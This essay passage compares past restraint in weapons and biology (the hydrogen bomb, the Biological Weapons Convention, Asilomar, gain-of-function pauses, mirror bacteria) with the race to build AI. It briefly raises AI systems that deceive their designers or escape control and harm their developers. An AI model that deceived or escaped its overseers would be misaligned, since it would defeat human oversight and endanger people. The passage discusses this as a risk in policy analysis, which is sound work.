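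York had the advantage of hindsight. In 1950 nobody could be sure that the Soviets would take until 1955 to develop their bomb, and a lucky idea could have saved them years. His timetable also assumes that Americans would have recognised what the Layer Cake test was and responded at once. They did, however, have the means to detect Soviet tests. York also judged the matter as an insider, having helped to build the weapons whose necessity he came to doubt.

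Sakharov, who became a leading critic of the Soviet government, thought American restraint would have failed. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his circle already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing would have dissuaded them from developing it. He believed they would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity.

Soviet behaviour before 1950 gives him some support. In 1945, after press reports of a possible superbomb, the head of the secret police sent a physicist to question Niels Bohr about it. Soviet scientists were working on a hydrogen bomb by 1948, well before Truman's decision. But Stalin's government expanded that work, adding the team that included Sakharov, because it took information from the spy Klaus Fuchs as proof of an intensive American effort, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. The United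 States had not yet begun such an effort, so Soviet leaders were reacting partly to a threat they had overestimated, much as Compton had in 1942.

Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from the inside, but as a scientist he was not present when Stalin made his decisions. Physics Today notes that Sakharov had also justified his own work by the danger of an American monopoly. Each country's scientists thought the other government was the worse actor. Stalin died in March 1953, before either Soviet test, so even if Sakharov was right about Stalin's views, Stalin's successors might have responded differently to an American offer.

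York and Sakharov can both be right. York's worst case already includes a Soviet government that ignores American restraint, and he argues that the United States would have been safe anyway. They disagree mainly about how much the United States could have gained by restraint. To use invented numbers, if a lasting agreement was worth 50 units and running five months behind would have done one unit of harm, offering the pledge made sense if its chance of success was above about 2 per cent. If being behind would have done 50 units of harm, as people who spoke of surrender believed, the chance would have had to be above 50 per cent.

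The history of the hydrogen bomb is good evidence that someone would have built it anyway, but much weaker evidence that the United States had to build it first. The atomic bomb supports the claim that it matters who builds a weapon, since a nuclear-armed Hitler would have been a catastrophe, but Germany never built one. In both cases people treated evidence that a rival could build a weapon as evidence that the rival was building it, or would build it whatever they themselves did.

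### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Truman could decide whether the United States built a hydrogen bomb because the government controlled the laboratories, the fissile material and the finished weapons. If he had refused, no American company could have built one. No American AI company today can make its competitors hold back, and the president would need new laws or the companies' consent to stop them all. Bombs also earned their makers nothing until a government paid for them, whereas AI companies make money from each new model and use that money to train the next.

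Fermi and Rabi's pledge relied on explosions that other countries could detect from thousands of miles away. AI has no equivalent signal, since a company can test a dangerous model in private and use it for research without releasing it. Conditional promises about AI therefore need inspectors, which Fermi and Rabi thought their pledge did not. Nuclear weapons development was not always easy to detect either. Germany missed the Manhattan Project, which had more than 100,000 workers.

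A hydrogen bomb is dangerous mainly because of what people may do with it. The test of March 1954 went badly wrong, but the bomb did not copy itself, deceive its designers or choose a target. An AI system that escapes control could harm its own developers first, so they should worry more about a rushed design, and less about a rival winning, than American officials did in 1950.

York's argument for waiting is harder to apply to AI, though. He could accept a delay of a few months because the United States already had enough atomic bombs to deter an attack. A country that waited to build superintelligence might have no comparable protection if its rival succeeded, particularly if a small lead in AI grows as quickly as some developers expect. Existing nuclear weapons might still deter an attack, but they would be little use against a rival's AI that had escaped everyone's control.

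## Biological weapons and pauses in biological research

Nobody proposed Fermi and Rabi's pledge to Stalin, so we cannot learn from the history of the hydrogen bomb how a rival would have responded to an American decision to hold back. Biology provides better evidence because governments and scientists have halted work in that field. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. Geneticists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, and virologists did the same in 2012. More recently, biologists who had hoped to create "mirror" bacteria have abandoned the idea.

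### A weapon too cheap to invent

In the summer of 1963, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist consulting for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, toured Fort Detrick, the army's centre for biological weapons research. When he asked about a tall building with fake windows, a colonel told him that they made anthrax spores there, which would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he soon saw the low price as the best reason to stop. The United States was one of the few countries that could afford nuclear weapons, so it had nothing to gain from a weapon of similar power that anybody could afford.

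In *The Problem of Biological Weapons*, Meselson (2001) describes the American programme as "pioneering a technology" that was hard to create but relatively easy to copy. The risk from worse actors then becomes a reason for a careful country not to build the weapon first, because doing so would show them how.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country with biological weapons has a 1 per cent chance of using them in a given year. With two such countries, the chance that at least one uses them is about 2 per cent a year. If American research made the weapons cheap enough for eight more countries to acquire, the chance would rise to nearly 10 per cent. The United States would gain little, because it could already destroy any attacker with nuclear weapons.

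Meselson could not put this to a president until Richard Nixon chose Henry Kissinger, Meselson's friend from Harvard, as his national security adviser. In 1969 the new administration reviewed the biological weapons programme, which policymakers had not examined for 15 years. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan reconstructed the debate in a 2009 case study for the National Defense University. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive programme, but Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, was willing to give it up. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons unconditionally and limited research to defence.

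Nixon had not yet decided about toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, although they seem to have had no immediate use for them. Meselson told Statecraft that the Chiefs disliked setting a precedent for giving anything up. Nixon banned toxins too, in February 1970. According to Meselson, Kissinger later said that Nixon had cared only about a passage on how he could credibly renounce nerve gas but accept botulism.

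It is unclear how much the United States gave up. Meselson remembers that the armed services were reluctant to buy germ weapons because nobody could say how many aircraft an attack would need, and he doubts that the military ever adopted one as standard. But in 2001 he wrote that it had adopted the bacterium that causes tularemia as a standard lethal agent, stockpiled several others and tested such weapons at sea in 1968. His written account is more specific, and Tucker agreed in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the programme had just reached fruition when Nixon ended it. The United States therefore gave up a working weapon that it did not need.

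The Biological Weapons Convention, which grew out of a British proposal, opened for signature in April 1972. It bans countries from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the British draft had also banned research and provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

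Meselson thinks a treaty can be useful even without inspectors. A former Soviet negotiator once asked him to imagine a committee discussing whether to start a secret programme. The generals favour it, but a foreign ministry official asks how its discovery would affect other negotiations. That objection may sometimes prevail, but it did not stop the Soviet programme.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leaders approved a massive expansion. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production sites, according to Leitenberg. At least seven factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of receiving an order.

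In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) tries to explain the decision. He and Leitenberg had published a long history of the programme in 2012, based partly on interviews with its former scientists. Those scientists had no access to decisions at the highest level, and the official papers are still secret, so much of the explanation is informed guesswork.

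He traces the expansion largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist with access to the Soviet leadership. Soviet genetics was far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed it in favour of a crank theory, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. He probably argued that the Americans were likely to use genetic engineering to make deadlier germs. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, needed help against colleagues who thought germ weapons were pointless in a nuclear age.

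Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's renunciation may have strengthened those colleagues. Smirnov probably replied that the Americans had lied and had moved their programme into companies and universities. The KGB made a worse-actor argument to weapons scientists, telling them that the Soviet Union had to develop biological weapons because the United States was still doing so, although the United States had already stopped.

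The United States tried to prove that it had ended its biological weapons program. Reporters watched the destruction of the stockpile, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited laboratories that the army was handing over to cancer researchers. He complained that his visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the program had ended but did not necessarily tell others.

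American intelligence also undermined the message. Before and after Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the army used a double agent to feed the Soviets false information about American germ weapons, including a claim that the programme was continuing in secret. The White House found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the deception might have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it did not affect the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, since the lies might have encouraged the anthrax work within a programme that Soviet leaders wanted anyway.

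### Sverdlovsk and the admission

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, or 68 according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American analysts found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site in satellite images from that spring, according to the National Security Archive. But some American allies and independent experts thought the evidence was weak, and Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible for much of the 1980s.

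Meselson changed his mind after visiting the city. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped the victims' homes and workplaces. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran downwind from the laboratory to the city's southern limit, and livestock had died along the same line further south.

Western governments had learned much more in 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as 15 times to close the programme, without success. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, acknowledged that the military had caused it. That September Russia admitted to violating the convention until March 1992, as the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Admits It Violated Pact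 on Biological Warfare* (1992) reported. It agreed to open its laboratories but never gave outsiders access to the main military ones. Russia withdrew the admission under Vladimir Putin.

A government broke the treaty for 17 years, and even an accident that killed dozens of people in a large city did not settle whether it was doing so. Critics of conditional restraint can cite this as strong evidence that a rival can easily cheat.

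### Whether the United States was worse off

The Soviet Union, the worse actor, built biological weapons after the United States stopped, yet the United States suffered no obvious harm. Leitenberg says that Soviet delivery systems could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, and that he found no evidence of a germ warhead for long-range missiles. The likely targets were Europe and China. America's allies were therefore in more danger than America, and Zilinskas thinks NATO countries were poorly prepared for a biological attack.

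American germ weapons would not have protected people from a biological attack. Vaccines, masks and early warning might have, and the convention permitted work on all of these. The threat of nuclear retaliation also remained. Some people may have neglected defence because they trusted the convention, which would be a real drawback of the policy. But the remedy would have been better intelligence and defences.

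The Soviets probably would not have done less if the Americans had continued. Leitenberg reports that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the older American programme. The Pentagon had published technical details of its germ bomblets, which the Soviets apparently obtained and copied. This is the best available evidence for Meselson's argument that a pioneer teaches others. It also means that the renunciation came too late to keep American methods from the Soviet Union.

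The treaty's effect on other countries is harder to judge. Iraq and South Africa both had biological weapons programmes in the 1980s, but not many countries followed them. Meselson says it is very difficult to know whether more would have done so without the treaty.

The case shows that a country can sometimes refuse to build a weapon even when a hostile rival will build it. The United States could risk being wrong about the Soviet Union because it had another way to deter an attack. It was also fortunate that no war tested either side's plans.

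### Asilomar

While Soviet scientists were secretly learning to engineer germs, Western scientists were pausing some of the same research. In the early 1970s, Western scientists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after a colleague worried that the bacterium might spread the virus among people.

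In July 1974 he and ten other American scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and that scientists should not yet do the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biology, issued binding guidelines for the research it supported. The conference also influenced the biosafety levels that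 laboratories now use worldwide, according to ORF Middle East.

The guidelines became looser from 1978, partly because scientists had used the time to test their fears. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA experiments needed few special precautions. Berg's pause was useful because biologists knew how to test whether the danger was real. Amodei thinks a pause in AI in 2023 would not have been useful, because researchers had little to study then.

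Scientists had good reasons to comply with the pause in 1974. Few laboratories had mastered the methods, and their leaders knew one another. Most laboratories depended on public grants, so the NIH could punish them for ignoring its rules. Many scientists also feared that Congress would impose stricter rules if they did not regulate themselves. The pause lasted only about seven months, and anyone who waited could expect to resume the same work.

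Almost nobody stood to make a fortune by breaking the pause, either. Herbert Boyer, who signed Berg's letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after the pause ended. Berg wrote in 2008 that such an agreement would be much harder to reach once scientists worked for companies.

The race to make human insulin in bacteria soon gave some idea of how much harder it is to restrict research when laboratories are competing. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. They said they later destroyed the results and began again. Genentech avoided many of the restrictions by building its insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. A Harvard team had to use a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England because the American rules required more containment than its own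 laboratory had.

The Harvard team went to a more secure laboratory because the rules applied to its researchers wherever they worked, so it is an exception to the usual warning about research moving abroad.

### Making viruses more dangerous

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately created forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily among people. The scientists wanted to know which mutations might allow it to, so that health officials could watch for them. Critics feared that the new viruses could escape, or that someone might use the published methods to make a weapon.

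Thirty-nine flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in the research in January 2012. It lasted a year. As with Asilomar, few people could do the experiments, and they knew one another. But the two teams already had their main results, and both published their papers during the pause.

In October 2014, after several accidents at US government laboratories, the White House stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such research. By early 2019 officials had approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka.

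Opponents of these pauses often say that the work will move to less careful laboratories abroad. The best-known example is the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which altered bat coronaviruses under an American grant while the pause was in force. Some of its coronavirus research took place under less strict containment than many Western virologists thought wise. But the grant began before the pause, and in 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover the planned experiments. The work was in Wuhan because Americans had chosen a Chinese partner, and a gap in the rules allowed it to continue. This is true whether or not the covid pandemic began with a laboratory accident, which is still in dispute.

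Other evidence is mixed. In 2013, a few months after the voluntary pause ended, a team in Harbin, China, reported that it had made more than a hundred hybrids of bird flu and human flu. China clearly had scientists who could do such work, but nothing suggests that they did it because of a Western pause. The American funding pause affected Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam because he relied partly on American money.

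Research can also fall outside the rules without moving abroad. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined parts of two covid strains. The university said they had not needed federal approval because federal money had not directly paid for the experiments. Properly testing the claim about research abroad would require comparing the number of such experiments in each country before and after a pause, which is difficult because scientists disagree about which experiments count.

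In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a germ more harmful or more contagious. He also ended American funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for writing a replacement policy. Cutting off foreign laboratories stops Americans from paying for risky work there, but it also reduces American influence, because a laboratory that finds another funder no longer has to follow American rules.

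### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Because immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

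In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they do not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

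Those researchers had hoped to learn how life works, and companies might have used mirror bacteria to make drugs, since mirror proteins can last longer in the body than ordinary ones. But enthusiasm faded as the researchers consulted experts in other fields, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. A chemist who builds cells may know little about immune systems or soil ecology, so a group of careful specialists can miss a danger until someone outside their field points it out.

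In February 2025, nearly 100 experts at a meeting held in the spirit of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, according to ECOticias. Scientists held further meetings in Paris and Manchester that year, and a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium. The World Health Organization published a warning in February 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wants scientists and funders to begin with a code of conduct and voluntary promises, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

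Scientists have given up little through this restraint so far, because nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without one. Deciding which intermediate steps to restrict is harder. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board said laboratories had already made several basic mirror parts, including enzymes, and that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. A ban on the finished organism would leave scientists free to make most of its parts, but banning the parts would stop some useful medical research.

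Research on mirror life also requires wider agreement than the other research, because a single escape could cause the harm scientists have warned about. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who helped write the warning, told AAI (2025) that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". So far, the scientists have only had to persuade people who have no product to protect.

### Which conditions hold for AI

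| Case | Reward for going ahead | How easily others could check | Who could do it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Small for the United States, larger in Soviet eyes | Very hard | Several states | The United States stopped and the Soviet Union expanded |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientific credit, with profits still years away | Fairly easy in a small, open field | A small number of laboratories | The pause held until scientists agreed on rules |
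| More dangerous viruses | Grants, publications and possible health benefits | Easy for publicly funded work, hard otherwise | Many laboratories | Pauses held where they applied, with gaps and exemptions |
| Mirror bacteria | Small, because other methods give most of the benefit | Untested | Nobody yet | No known attempts |

The clearest difference from AI is the reward for going ahead. A geneticist who waited seven months in 1974 lost very little, while a leading AI company that waited could lose customers, staff and investors. The insulin race is a closer comparison than the moratorium, and within about a year scientists in that race began to break rules or look for ways around them.

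Verification is probably easier for AI than for biological weapons. A vaccine factory can make anthrax, and a germ laboratory may fit in one building. The data centres that train frontier models are much easier to find, though inspectors would still have to find out what was running inside. Meselson thinks the drug industry's trade association helped to defeat inspections under the biological weapons treaty, even though the head of Merck told him he would have welcomed inspections. AI companies also have secrets to protect, so governments should involve the companies' engineers early if they want inspections that the companies can accept.

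The number of capable developers is more encouraging. Only a few companies can train the best AI models, and their leaders know one another about as well as Berg's colleagues did. But other developers are close behind, so the group that must agree would soon grow. The leading companies are also privately funded, so government can restrain them through laws or control of chips, but it can't withdraw a grant as the NIH could.

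Meselson's argument applies to AI better than most of this history does. Rivals learn so much from a leading AI company that the company has a strong reason to delay a dangerous advance nobody else is close to making. The argument is weaker once rivals know how to make the advance themselves. Nixon's decision, similarly, could not undo what the Soviets had learned from American research.

A ban on superintelligence that still allowed useful AI would resemble the proposed ban on mirror bacteria, which would still allow mirror drugs. The line is easier to draw in biology, where the dangerous step is fairly distinct from the useful ones because mirror bacteria can reproduce, unlike mirror molecules. The same training that improves AI products also brings developers closer to superintelligence, and they may not know which training run will produce it until the run is over.
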